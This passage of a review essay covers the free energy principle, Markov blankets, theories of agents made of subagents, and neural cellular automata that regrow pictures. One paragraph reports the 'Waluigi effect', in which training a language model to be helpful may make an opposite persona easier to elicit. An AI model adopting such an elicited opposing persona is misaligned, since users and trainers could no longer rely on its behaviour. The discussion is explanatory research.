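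Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examined simple linear systems in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022) and found that the principle's requirements hold only for a narrow range of parameters. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) reports similar difficulty in two standard models of systems out of equilibrium, as all living things are. By contrast, *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites work in which the chance of finding a blanket approaches certainty as a system gains variables. That work allows "soft" blankets, which separate a system from its surroundings only imperfectly, and measures the imperfection with an index that is zero for a perfect blanket.

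The two sets of results are compatible, and together they pose a problem for the theory. The theorems seldom apply because they require strict Markov blankets, which are rare. Soft blankets occur in almost any large system, so finding one around a tissue is very weak evidence that the tissue is an agent.

Bruineberg and colleagues raise a different problem in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). In statistics, a Markov blanket is part of a model and identifies which variables a researcher can ignore. Free-energy theorists often treat it as a physical boundary, such as a cell membrane. But a researcher who chooses different variables for the same tissue may get a different blanket, and cannot determine from the mathematics alone which one is real. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues for a continuum between the two uses. That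 may be right, but a claim that a blanket is a physical boundary needs physical evidence. An experimenter could hold a proposed boundary fixed, change something outside it, and see whether the inside changes.

Step 4 needs an extra assumption even if the earlier steps hold. De Vries notes that a system's internal states can be read as beliefs in more than one way. A robot's designer chooses which reading to use, but nobody has chosen one for a tissue, so step 4 has to assume one.

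### A flame, a crowd and two strangers

*Control flow in active inference systems* (Fields, Fabrocini and colleagues, 2023) applies the free-energy principle to every physical system that keeps its identity while interacting weakly with its surroundings. A candle flame seems to qualify, since it keeps its shape, recovers from a light draught and melts the wax that feeds it. Its molecules leave within moments, but a modeller can define the blanket by regions of space instead of by particular molecules. Two flames held close together merge into one. Their gases mix directly, which breaks condition 1, yet the merged flame is as good a candidate for an agent as either original flame.

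Fields and colleagues separately classify more interesting systems, which detect their own actions only through the environment's response. Cells are in this category because their signalling pathways do not monitor their actions directly. But this criterion is of limited help in distinguishing cells from a candle flame, because the flame is also affected by its own heat through the wax.

A crowd is a harder case because whether it has a boundary depends on which influences the modeller includes, as Bruineberg and colleagues would expect. If only pushing matters, the people at the edge of a tightly packed crowd act as a blanket for those in the middle. They no longer do once someone in the middle reads a message from outside on a phone, because the message doesn't pass through the people at the edge. A dispersing crowd also has no steady state to return to.

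Now take two strangers reading in the same room, who ignore each other completely. Put their two blankets together and the pair has a blanket. Because neither affects the other, their free energies simply add up:

F(pair) = F(first) + F(second)

Whenever each reader's free energy falls, so does the pair's. The pair therefore minimises free energy, even though it has no goal of its own. Much the same is true of Kaufmann's pooled group, since its pairs live on separate rings. If the readers do interact, the pair may not even minimise free energy. For example, two people who share a thermostat and want different temperatures can each lower their own free energy by raising the other's.

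A better sign of a larger agent is that its parts compensate when others are lost or stop working. If one of the strangers falls asleep, the other goes on reading as before. When a sea urchin embryo loses half its cells, the remaining cells change what they build and still form a whole larva.

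## When the goals of the parts and the whole conflict

A body benefits when a damaged cell kills itself, but the cell loses everything it was regulating. Two levels conflict when some available change would lower the whole's error (its distance from its set point) but raise a part's, or the reverse. By this definition conflict is common, and it doesn't have to end in breakdown. Pezzulo and Levin describe living things at every level as constantly working to stop their parts from turning toward local goals.

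Theorists disagree about why this work sometimes fails. Levin blames lost connections between the parts. Others blame too much control from above, or an arrangement that leaves some members worse off than they would be alone.

### How concern for a group fades with size

Suppose that each of n agents chooses a number x. Its own set point is 0, but the group's set point is a mean of 1. Each agent minimises

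x² + L(m − 1)²

where m is the group's mean and L is the weight the agent gives to the group's error. (This is an illustration, not a model of real cells or AI agents.) One agent controls only 1/n of the mean, so its best choice satisfies

2x + (2L/n)(m − 1) = 0

When everyone does this, they all choose the same x, so m = x and

x = L/(n + L)

With L = 2, two agents each choose x = 0.5, but a hundred agents each choose about 0.02, even though each gives the group error the same weight in both cases. If one of the hundred raised its x by 0.1, its own error would rise by 0.014 and the weighted group error would fall by only 0.004.

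All hundred agents would do better if they moved together. The total that each is trying to minimise is about 1.92 when they all choose 0.02, but it would be 0.67 if they all chose 2/3.

One remedy is to increase L as the group grows. A hundred agents choose 2/3 when L = 200. Another remedy is to let each agent see its own effect, by having it respond to its own distance from 1 instead of the group's. It then minimises x² + L(x − 1)² and chooses L/(1 + L), which is 2/3 for L = 2 in a group of any size. The simulated cells of Friston and colleagues could also see their own effects, because each compared its signals with those expected at one particular place in the body.

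Shared genes can have the same effect over evolutionary time. A gene that sets x in every cell of a body moves the mean by the full amount, so if bodies compete on the same total, selection favours x = 2/3 even though no cell can detect its own effect. Some conflict remains at x = 2/3, because raising x further would bring the mean closer to 1 but increase every cell's own error.

### Bennett's result on tight constraints

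In this example, stronger coupling always helps the group. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that control from above can also break a group apart. Michael Timothy Bennett, of the Australian National University, revised the paper in February 2026, and the revised version rests on these definitions:

- A vocabulary is a finite set of conditions that a system can impose on itself, such as "arm raised". A statement is any set of these conditions that can hold together.
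- A completion of a statement is any statement that contains it. The weakness of a statement is the number of its completions.
- A task is a set of inputs with a set of correct outputs.
- A policy is a statement that acts as a constraint. It is correct for a task if, among the completions of the inputs, it allows exactly the correct outputs.

For example, if a system has three independent conditions, a policy that fixes one of them has four completions, and a policy that fixes two of them has two completions. The first policy is weaker, so it leaves more options open.

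Bennett uses "delegation" to mean how far down a system the ability to adapt extends. A cell removed from a body may go on pursuing a goal, but a processor removed from a computing system does not, so spreading work across many processors is not delegation.

The main theorem, the Law of the Stack, concerns systems built in layers, such as cells, organs and organisms. Suppose the policy at one layer has N completions. Each completion supplies at most one condition to the vocabulary of the layer above, so the higher layer can express at most 2^N statements, and no policy there can have a weakness greater than 2^N. With four completions the limit is 16, and with 20 it is about a million.

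Bennett concludes that a higher layer can become more adaptable only if the layer below becomes less constrained. But the theorem only sets an upper limit on the higher layer's adaptability, so a system far below that limit could become more adaptable by switching to a different lower policy with the same number of completions.

The paper also claims that delegation is necessary for minimising free energy. If all the futures in which a system survives count as equally good, the free energy in bits is

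F = log₂(viable futures) − log₂(viable futures that the policy leaves open)

Bennett derives from this a lower bound on free energy, log₂(number of viable futures) − N. However, the viable futures are themselves statements at the upper layer, so there can be at most 2^N of them, and the bound is never above zero. Free energy defined this way is never negative anyway, so the bound adds no constraint.

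The result about cancer is a separate, simpler proposition. Each part of a collective has a set of policies correct for its own task. The collective has an identity if at least one policy belongs to every part's set. Control from above removes policies from these sets. The collective is over-constrained if no policy is left that all the parts share, and a "splinter" is any group of parts that still share one. The proposition is that if a collective is over-constrained but at least one part still has a policy, then whatever the system does can suit only some of its parts.

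For example, three colleagues want to arrange a meeting. Ann is free on Monday and Tuesday, Ben on Tuesday and Wednesday, and Cal on Tuesday and Thursday, so they can all meet on Tuesday. If a manager forbids Ann to hold meetings on Tuesdays, no day suits all three. Ben and Cal can still meet on Tuesday without Ann, which makes them a splinter.

The proof takes a few lines because the conclusion is nearly contained in the definitions. It assumes that all the parts share one vocabulary and that a collective needs a single policy correct for each of them. Liver cells and skin cells do very different things, so for a body this policy would have to describe the joint arrangement of all its cells. The proposition is also static, as Bennett acknowledges, so it cannot distinguish a brief clash from a permanent one. It does not imply that a splinter will grow or harm the other parts, and Bennett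 calls the condition cancer-like "purely by analogy".

A bigger limitation is that constraints can only do harm in this model. Removing options never creates a policy that the parts share, so the model cannot represent the benefits of enforcement. Before the manager intervened, there was a day that suited all three colleagues, but nothing ensured that they would choose it. A rule that all meetings take place on Tuesday leaves no choice of day, but it would have brought them together. The body's limits on cell division are rules of this kind.

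Bennett's advice has become more moderate. In the abstract posted in December 2024, Bennett recommended delegating control "to the greatest extent" in adverse conditions. In the 2026 version, Bennett recommends the weakest constraints sufficient for the desired behaviour, and warns that constraints can be too loose to stabilise any collective policy.

### Hierarchical and coalitional agency

With Bennett's model, we can determine whether a shared policy exists, but not how parts with different goals would settle on one. Jan Kulveit, who works on this problem, is a founder of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which studies systems of humans and AIs (Filan 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*).

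Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, calls an agent made of subagents a superagent. A system shows hierarchical agency if it is useful to treat at least two of its layers as agents, predicting what each layer does by attributing beliefs and goals to it. This is a working definition, and Kulveit says he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from agents that happen to be together.

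Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that does for agents made up of other agents what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. It should describe a company and its employees as the same type of object, and allow them to have different beliefs and to have goals about each other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Kulveit would also like it to define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. Active inference is a candidate because it expresses everything as beliefs, but the full theory does not yet exist.

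A comment on *Hierarchical Agency* proposes a more exact test. We can attribute intent to a decision if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a coin, and both flip. Flipping could be the single best choice for a player who thinks the other would exploit any definite choice. But if we treat the pair as one agent, it has no opponent, and flipping can never be better than the best definite outcome. We can therefore attribute intent to each player's decision but not to the pair's. If each player makes a definite choice, we can attribute intent to the pair's decision too.

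Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wants a scale-free theory, in which the same principles hold at every level. A theory with three layers that each work differently would be hierarchical but not scale-free. Ngo says in the mentor profile *Richard Ngo* that existing frameworks do a poor job of describing agents that merge with or threaten each other. In Ngo's view, active inference gives one level a special status because it treats an agent as cooperative on the inside and strategic only toward outsiders. Ngo's alternative, coalitional agency, treats every agent as a coalition of subagents that both compete and cooperate, and treats each subagent as a smaller coalition.

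The usual way to combine agents in economics comes from a theorem by John Harsanyi. Under certain assumptions about rationality, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Ngo objects that this makes coalitions fragile. For example, if Alice and Bob each value every extra slice of cake equally, whoever's utility has more weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the group is indifferent to who gets it, so even a tiny bribe could decide how the cake is divided.

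This case is less damaging than it looks. If cake sometimes costs less to provide to Alice and sometimes to Bob, giving it to whoever costs less to supply can leave both with more on average than an even split. If the members can also agree to lotteries, any deal that cannot be improved for one without hurting the other maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo replies that members can lie about their preferences or costs, and that whoever learns they will get nothing has an incentive to break the agreement.

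Ngo therefore thinks that a coalition should bargain over procedures instead of outcomes, and prefers procedures in which members do best by taking part honestly. In the standard example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Even this can reward strategy, since a cutter who knows that the other person loves icing can cut a smaller piece with all the icing on it. For larger agents, Ngo suggests that subagents could combine their predictions through a betting market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. He conjectures that agents who bargain well over procedures would often arrive at something like this, but describes the work as vague and tentative. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that the field has the equivalent of only five to ten full-time researchers.

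### When pooling benefits every member

Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Ngo proved more definite results in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes. As in active inference, the agent favours outcomes to which it gives a high probability. Its welfare from an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), and it acts by drawing an outcome at random from Pᵢ.

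Agents can pool their distributions in two ways, using weights βᵢ that add up to 1:

- Linear pool: P(o) = Σᵢ βᵢ Pᵢ(o)
- Logarithmic pool: P(o) = (1/Z) Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1

An agent gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the pool than under its own distribution:

Δᵢ = Σₒ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σₒ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o) > 0

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove the following:

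- With only two possible outcomes, if two agents with different distributions pool logarithmically and one gains, the other must lose.
- With three or more outcomes, groups of any size exist in which every member gains from a logarithmic pool.
- In a linear pool, if any member gains, another must lose.
- Groups of any size also exist in which at least one member loses from a logarithmic pool, whatever positive weights they use.
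- An agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses.
- If a distribution can be divided into members who all gain, so can every distribution close enough to it.

An invented example shows how everyone can gain. Two agents have the same favourite outcome, A, but different second choices, and they pool with equal weights.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Each agent's expected welfare |
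|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.36 |
| Second agent alone | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.32 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

A logarithmic pool multiplies the agents' probabilities, so an outcome that either agent strongly dislikes becomes unlikely. If two agents share a favourite but have different second choices, each gives up some probability on its second choice, and the favourite becomes more likely. A linear pool works like picking one agent at random to decide, so each agent may end up with the other's second choice.

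Agents with different favourite outcomes may be impossible to reconcile. Suppose one gives A a probability of 0.8, the other gives B 0.8, and each divides the rest equally among the other outcomes. Each gains only if the pool gives its favourite more than 0.8, so they cannot both gain.

The gains in the table are less impressive than they seem, because either agent could do better on its own. If the first agent chose A every time, its welfare would be −0.11, compared with −0.32 in the pool. Joining benefits only an agent that would otherwise choose at random from its own distribution. This assumption may be reasonable for a language model, which usually picks its next word partly at random, but it is odd for an agent pursuing a goal.

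The paper also says that slightly altered copies of one agent cannot all gain by pooling, but this holds only to a first approximation, where their small gains and losses cancel. For example, agents with the distributions (0.94, 0.032, 0.028) and (0.94, 0.028, 0.032) are nearly identical, yet both gain from an equal logarithmic pool, though only by about 0.0002.

Another theorem limits what we can learn by looking for subagents inside an AI model. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different distributions. We can therefore always describe a model as a coalition, and in many incompatible ways. Lee, Kondor and Ngo accept that their subagents need not correspond to any identifiable part of a trained network.

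They also apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make its opposite easier to elicit. Suppose a trainer gives more weight to a benevolent component but lets the model's overall behaviour change very little. If the other components that agree with it keep their weights, some opposing component must gain weight to cancel the change. A trainer who lets the overall behaviour change enough does not face the same trade-off.

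### Do the diagnoses contradict each other?

The group of n agents can fail in each of the ways these theorists describe. A hundred agents with L = 2 stay near 0 because each responds too little to the group's error. *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* calls cancer an inevitable failure of this sort. Now suppose the group needs a mean of at least 0.5 to survive, but a rule stops any agent from choosing more than 0.3. Increasing L cannot help, so someone has to relax the rule, as Bennett would recommend. Or suppose one agent gives the group's error no weight. Every x above 0 then makes it worse off, so it will leave or cheat if it can, unless the others compensate or stop it.

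These diagnoses are compatible because they can explain different failures, and a collective could have several of these problems at once. To find out which applies, one could separately test giving the agents better information about their effect on the group, lifting a rule, and compensating a member who is losing out.

Levin's and Bennett's accounts conflict when they recommend opposite treatments for the same failure. Requiring every agent to choose at least 0.6 would rescue the group of a hundred, but by tightening a constraint. Similarly, Levin expects more coupling through gap junctions to bring a stray cell back to the body's goals, but this coupling also pulls cells toward a single voltage. In Bennett's model, that could leave the tissue with no workable policy if its cells need different voltages. The tadpole experiments that blocked gap junctions did not test whether the cells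 were over-constrained.

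## Neural cellular automata as a test of self-repairing collectives

Biologists cannot read everything that a cell in a salamander's stump senses and stores, so they struggle to tell whether the tissue holds a record of the limb or only follows local rules. Researchers can inspect every number in every simulated cell while a simulation runs. One such simulation, the neural cellular automaton, is a grid of cells that all run the same small trained neural network and receive information only from their neighbours. Some of these grids grow a picture from a single cell and rebuild it after damage.

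Ordinary cellular automata date from the 1940s. Their cells are typically either on or off, and a hand-written rule sets each cell's next state from the current states around it. Trying every rule to find one that produces a chosen picture is infeasible, because a flat grid where each cell responds to a 3 × 3 block has 2^512 possible rules (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026, *A New Kind of Network?*). In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network, so that a computer could learn the rule from the picture.

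### One step of the automaton

The usual test picture is a lizard emoji. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) rebuilt the 2020 method with a lizard 40 pixels across on a 72 × 72 cell grid.

Each cell holds 16 numbers, called channels. Three are its red, green and blue values, and the fourth, alpha, is its opacity. The other 12 have no assigned meaning, so training can turn them into signals or memory. At the start every channel in the grid is zero, except in one seed cell, whose alpha and hidden channels are set to 1. Each step then has four parts:

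1. **Perception.** The cell reads its own 16 channels. For each channel it also estimates how fast the value changes from left to right and from top to bottom, which makes 48 numbers in all.
2. **Update.** The network turns the 48 numbers into 128 intermediate values, replaces the negative ones with zero, and turns the result into 16 changes, one for each channel.
3. **Random timing.** Each cell applies its changes with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise stays as it is, so the cells share no clock.
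4. **Life and death.** A cell counts as alive if it or any of its eight neighbours has an alpha above 0.1. The program checks this before and after the update, and sets all 16 channels to zero in any cell that fails either check. The pattern can therefore grow only at its edges.

In symbols, a cell's state s changes by

s(t + 1) = s(t) + m f(p(t))

where p is the list of 48 numbers, f is the network, and m is 1 if the cell updates and 0 if it does not. The left-to-right estimate comes from a Sobel filter, a standard way to detect edges in images. It multiplies the 3 × 3 block by these fixed weights and adds up the results:

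| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −2 | 0 | +2 |
| −1 | 0 | +1 |

The top-to-bottom filter is the same grid turned on its side. Suppose alpha is 1 throughout the lizard and 0 outside it. A cell deep inside the body gets 0 from both filters. A cell just inside a straight right-hand edge has ones in the left and middle columns and zeros in the right one, so it gets −4 from the left-to-right filter. That value shows which side the edge is on, but not whether the cell is in a leg or the tail. The cell has to get that information through the hidden channels, which carry it at most one cell per step.

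The network has about 8,000 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, and every cell uses the same ones. The weights of its last layer start at zero, so an untrained automaton does nothing.

### Training it to grow, persist and repair

The program runs the automaton for a random number of steps between 64 and 96, then compares the four visible channels with the target picture. The loss is the average squared difference:

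L = mean of (visible channels − target)²

Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, works back through all the steps to find how each weight affected the loss. The program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

If every run begins from the seed, the automaton learns to draw a lizard but has no training in what to do next. When Mordvintsev and colleagues let such patterns run on, some exploded, some decayed and a few happened to be stable. Their solution was a sample pool, a store of 1,024 patterns that all begin as seeds. Each round of training goes as follows:

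1. Draw eight patterns from the pool at random.
2. Replace the worst one with a fresh seed, so that the network keeps practising growth from the beginning.
3. To train for repair, erase a random circular area in some of the others. A later replication, also called *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, damages three of the eight.
4. Run all eight for 64 to 96 steps and adjust the weights.
5. Put the results back in the pool.

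A pattern that the program has sampled several times may be hundreds of steps old, but its target is still the same lizard. The network therefore has to learn to maintain the picture as well as produce it. Masumori and colleagues ran 10,000 training rounds with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.002.

### What damage training changes

Mordvintsev and colleagues found that automata trained with the pool alone often repaired some damage, though their training included no damage. Those trained on damage repaired it much better, especially when the hole was near the centre.

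Spitznagel and Keuper put numbers on repair. They scored how different a picture looks from its target, made a hole after 149 steps, and scored the picture again 300 steps later:

recovery = (error after damage − final error) / (error after damage − error before damage)

A score of 100% means complete repair, and a negative score means the picture kept getting worse after the damage. An automaton trained with a pool that included damaged patterns scored 58.74%. The same design trained without the pool scored −196.18%, meaning that the further deterioration was almost twice as large as the original damage.

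This comparison exaggerates the effect of damage training, because the second automaton was not trained to stay stable either and might have fallen apart even without a hole. A fair test needs a third automaton, trained with a pool of undamaged patterns. The 2020 article made that comparison but described the difference only in words.

Spitznagel and Keuper also varied how the cells read their surroundings. A signal sent to every cell determined which of five emojis the automata drew, so the researchers could change the target partway through a run.

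| How a cell reads its surroundings | Weights | Recovery from a hole | Recovery after a change of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 3 × 3 Sobel filters | 8,000 | 84.9% | 93.6% |
| Learned 3 × 3 filters | 23,000 | 58.7% | 95.8% |
| Learned 5 × 5 filters | 51,000 | 89.6% | 98.3% |
| Learned 3 × 3 filters, plus 5 × 5 filters that skip alternate cells | 71,000 | 98.3% | 99.6% |

They conclude that cells repair better when they can sense more than their immediate neighbours. The first two rows look like an exception partly because of the measure. The learned 3 × 3 filters drew a much better picture before the damage (an error of 0.060 against 0.124), so they had more to regain, and their final picture was slightly better too (0.128 against 0.144). Conventional image networks that draw the whole picture in one pass scored 100% on the same measure, so a high score alone is not evidence that a collective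 repaired itself.

Repair is unreliable when the damage is unlike anything in training, as the automata that grew only from seeds show, but there are exceptions. *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) trained cells in three-dimensional shapes, such as houses, to indicate the direction in which material was missing. The researchers then started from a small cluster of cells and repeatedly added new ones where the existing cells indicated. This restored almost all the shapes with high accuracy, although training had never included so few cells. But the system also received a signal specifying the kind of shape, and the cells did not have to build the missing parts themselves.

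### Where the picture is

Masumori and colleagues examined how much of the lizard takes part in a repair. They trained eight automata, each with about 500 living cells, and erased every channel within 5 pixels of a chosen point. Cells far from the hole changed too, some after a delay, and the whole pattern took hundreds of steps to return to its usual state.

The researchers then blocked only very small updates (those averaging 0.01 or less per channel) outside a circle around the hole. Repair was significantly worse when the circle had a radius of 13 pixels or less, but not at 14 pixels, where the circle covered about 74% of the living cells.

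Even an undamaged lizard's hidden channels fluctuate slightly all the time, and Masumori and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that these fluctuations help with repair. But blocking small updates also prevents distant cells from responding to weak signals from the damaged area. Replacing the blocked updates with ones recorded from an undamaged run could separate the two explanations. Repair should improve if the fluctuations themselves help, but not if it depends on the cells' responses.

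Under either explanation, local rules are enough to repair a global form. Each cell receives information directly only from its 3 × 3 block. No cell compares the lizard with the target picture, because the picture is part of the training program and is absent after training. The cells also have no table of places like the one Friston and colleagues gave their simulated cells.

Every cell nevertheless contains the lizard in coded form. The target consists of 40 × 40 × 4 = 6,400 numbers, and each cell carries about 8,000 weights trained to reproduce it. The weights are more like a genome than a drawing, because the only obvious way to find out what they produce is to run them.

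The automaton also complicates the test for a stored target, in which an experimenter builds a wrong shape while keeping every cell's immediate surroundings normal. A lizard built this way would stay wrong, because its cells respond only to those surroundings. But the surroundings include the hidden channels. If training has given each part of the lizard its own hidden signature, nobody can build a wrong lizard entirely from normal 3 × 3 blocks, and the automaton may correct every wrong shape an experimenter can make. So if a tadpole's eye returned to its place after surgeons had moved it together with its neighbouring tissue, that would rule out adjustment to the nearest tissue alone, but not local rules that use signals passed from cell to cell.

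### Hijacking the collective

A group whose members rely on their neighbours' signals to repair it may also be easy to mislead. Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* on two automata whose weights they left unchanged.

The first came from *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020). Its cells lie in the shape of a handwritten digit and exchange signals until they agree on which digit they form. The researchers replaced 10% of the cells with adversaries, which ran a different network trained to make the whole group answer "eight". Training this network took about 2,000 steps, around a hundredth of what the original automaton needed. The adversaries usually succeeded, often even when they made up only 1% of the cells. When the researchers removed them after 200 steps, most digits returned to the right answer, so the adversaries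 had to keep signalling to maintain the false one.

The lizard was much harder to subvert:

| Goal of the adversaries | Share of cells | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tail | 10%, none of them in the tail | Varied between runs: the tail disappeared or shrank, or the pattern became unstable |
| Turn the lizard red | 10% | No effect on the original cells |
| Turn the lizard red | 20–30% | Unstable |
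| Turn the lizard red | 60% | Some original cells turned red, but the pattern became unstable when it ran for longer than in training |

Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the digit cells rely more on other cells' signals than the lizard cells do because their task requires it. Adding a stroke at the top can turn a 1 into a 7, and that information reaches the cells at the bottom only through many other cells. The lizard's cells never have to form a different pattern. If this explanation is right, a collective that can change its answer quickly will also be easier to mislead with false signals. Cells in both automata are at a disadvantage compared with real cells, because they have no equivalent of an immune system and encountered no cheating cells in training.

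The second kind of attack changed the state of every living cell and left the weights alone. At each step the program multiplied the cell's 16 channels by a 16 × 16 matrix A, trained to produce an altered lizard. This worked for a missing tail and for red and blue lizards. It worked less well for a missing head, since the lizard also lost the white markings on its back. The strength of the treatment is adjustable:

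A(k) = kA + (1 − k)I

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. With the tail-removing matrix, k = 1 gives a lizard without a tail, values between 0 and 1 give a partial tail, and negative values give a longer one. At more extreme negative values the lizard grew without limit, which Randazzo and colleagues compare to cancer. No cell had lost contact with its neighbours or changed its rule, so runaway growth in this model does not require cells to disconnect or mutate.

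When the treatment stopped, the tail grew back. The researchers found no treatment with an effect that lasted after it ended, whereas planarians that grow a second head after a few days in octanol keep regrowing two heads. The lizard automaton is therefore a poor model of those worms. A better model would need at least two stable patterns with the same weights.

### Signals that redirect growth

Later automata do have several possible targets. In *StampCA*, which Kevin Frans introduced in 2021, only the seed receives the instruction specifying which target to grow, and the cells must pass it on as they multiply. *Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025) gives every cell the instruction at every step. One set of weights can then grow any of the ten digits from the same seed. These digits recovered almost perfectly after losing half their pixels at random. Scattered losses are probably easier to repair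 than one large hole, because most of the missing cells still have living neighbours.

The automata of Spitznagel and Keuper work in a similar way. With every type of perception, they adopted a new target more completely than they repaired a hole. This makes them very easy to direct, but also means that they follow whoever controls the signal. Randazzo and colleagues suspected in 2021 that automata with several targets would be easier to subvert. Researchers could check this by repeating the adversary experiment on these newer automata.

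*On Growth and Form, and Function* redirects growth by changing the weights, using a method called low-rank adaptation. The simplest version adds a multiple of one fixed pattern to a matrix of weights W:

W′ = W + k a bᵀ

The lists a and b contain 176 numbers between them, compared with 6,144 in the original network's 128 × 48 matrix. One such change made an emoji wider and another made it taller, with k setting the amount. The two changes could be combined, and they worked at sizes outside the range used in training. They also resized other emojis that the researchers had trained from the same starting weights, and mostly kept the emojis' features intact.

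This shows that a small change to a rule shared by all the cells can alter the whole form in an orderly way, without instructions for individual cells. It is less clear that evolution works like this, because the directions for width and height came from training on resized pictures, and the transfer to other emojis depended on a common set of starting weights.

### Other tasks, and automata that compete

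*Neural cellular automata* (Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez, 2025) reviews the method as a framework for AI and for modelling how living things organise themselves. Masumori and colleagues are more cautious, saying that these automata are not realistic models of tissue repair.

In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), each cell holds bits instead of continuous numbers, and a learned circuit of logic gates replaces the neural network. Some of the resulting patterns withstand damage, so repair does not depend on cells making very fine adjustments. Xu and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, apply automata to puzzles in which a solver works out from a few pairs of coloured grids how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then makes the same change to a new grid. These puzzles require exact answers and a rule that works on unfamiliar grids, whereas the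 lizard automaton only has to return to one picture that it produced thousands of times in training.

Neural cellular automata are hard to scale to large grids. *Neural Cellular Automata: From Cells to Pixels* (2025) attributes this partly to the slow spread of information between neighbours and partly to the computing resources needed for training. Spitznagel and Keuper needed 14 gigabytes of memory to train on a single 256 × 256 picture, and a 512 × 512 picture would not fit in 24 gigabytes. They avoided this problem by growing a compressed version of the picture and expanding it with a separate network, but that network is a central component that can access the entire grid. Results from a lizard of 500 cells may not hold for much larger collectives that use only local signals.

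The biggest difference from a body is that the lizard's cells have nothing to gain from cheating. An outside trainer chose the picture and adjusted the weights until the cells produced it. A cell cannot copy itself with altered weights, so no lineage of cells can spread at the lizard's expense. Even the adversaries pursued an objective the researchers gave them.

Zhang, Risi and Darlow's *Petri Dish NCA* comes closer to the evolutionary problem by putting several automata, each with its own network, on one grid and training them throughout the simulation. According to Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, each one continually learns to grow while adapting to the others. But the programmers still wrote this objective, and whole automata compete rather than the cells within one pattern. A test of enforcement would need competition both between cells and between whole patterns.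 Researchers could let the weights of individual lizard cells mutate and spread into neighbouring cells, and let lizards that keep their shape produce more new lizards. With selection only between cells, the weights that spread fastest should take over, regardless of their effect on the lizard. Adding selection between lizards would show how strong it has to be to preserve repair, and whether cells evolve ways to suppress the mutants.

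## Whether cells and tissues really have goals

A planarian fragment regrows a worm, and the lizard automaton regrows a picture that none of its cells can look up. Whether either one has a goal depends partly on what the word means. Biologists and philosophers use it in at least four senses:

1. A set-point goal is a state to which a system returns after a disturbance.
2. A predictive goal is an aim that an observer attributes to a system because doing so predicts what the system will do.
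3. A functional goal is an outcome that explains why a system is the way it is, either because natural selection favoured ancestors that achieved it or because achieving it keeps the system going.
4. A represented goal is an end that something inside the system stands for in advance, and that matters to the system.

These can come apart. Someone who has resolved to give up smoking has a represented goal, even if every disturbance leads back to cigarettes. The claims that make up the theory of nested agents also need different kinds of goal:

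| Claim | Kind of goal it needs |
|---|---|
| A cell regulates its acidity and energy supply | Set-point |
| A tissue pursues a shape that none of its cells pursues alone | Set-point, for the tissue as a whole |
| Treating a tissue as an agent helps biologists to control it | Predictive |
| A cancer cell falls back on the goals of its single-celled ancestors | Functional |
| A voltage pattern stores the shape that the body will build | Represented, though it need not matter to the tissue |
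| Cells and tissues have preferences of their own | Represented |

### The intentional stance applied to cells

Biologists describe cells as hunting prey or finding their way, but many would add that they don't mean it literally. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) object to this caution. In a passage that Mind Matters (2020) quotes, they reject the "simplistic essentialism" in which humans have real goals and everything else only seems to. They propose a continuum of agency instead. SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose* (2020) points out that they are not claiming cells are conscious.

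Dennett had long defended the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program can anticipate its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing its code. In Dennett's view, if this works reliably, there is no further fact about whether the program really wants to win.

Levin gives the idea a practical form in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*. He ranks systems by their "persuadability", meaning the kind of tool that changes their behaviour most efficiently. One changes a clock's behaviour by rebuilding it, a thermostat's by turning its dial, a dog's by training it and a person's by giving reasons. By this standard, a tissue has a goal if a biologist can change a setting and leave the cells to work out the details. Planarians that keep growing two heads after a few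 days in octanol fit this fairly well. But octanol is less reliable than a thermostat's dial, since only a quarter of the worms grew two heads.

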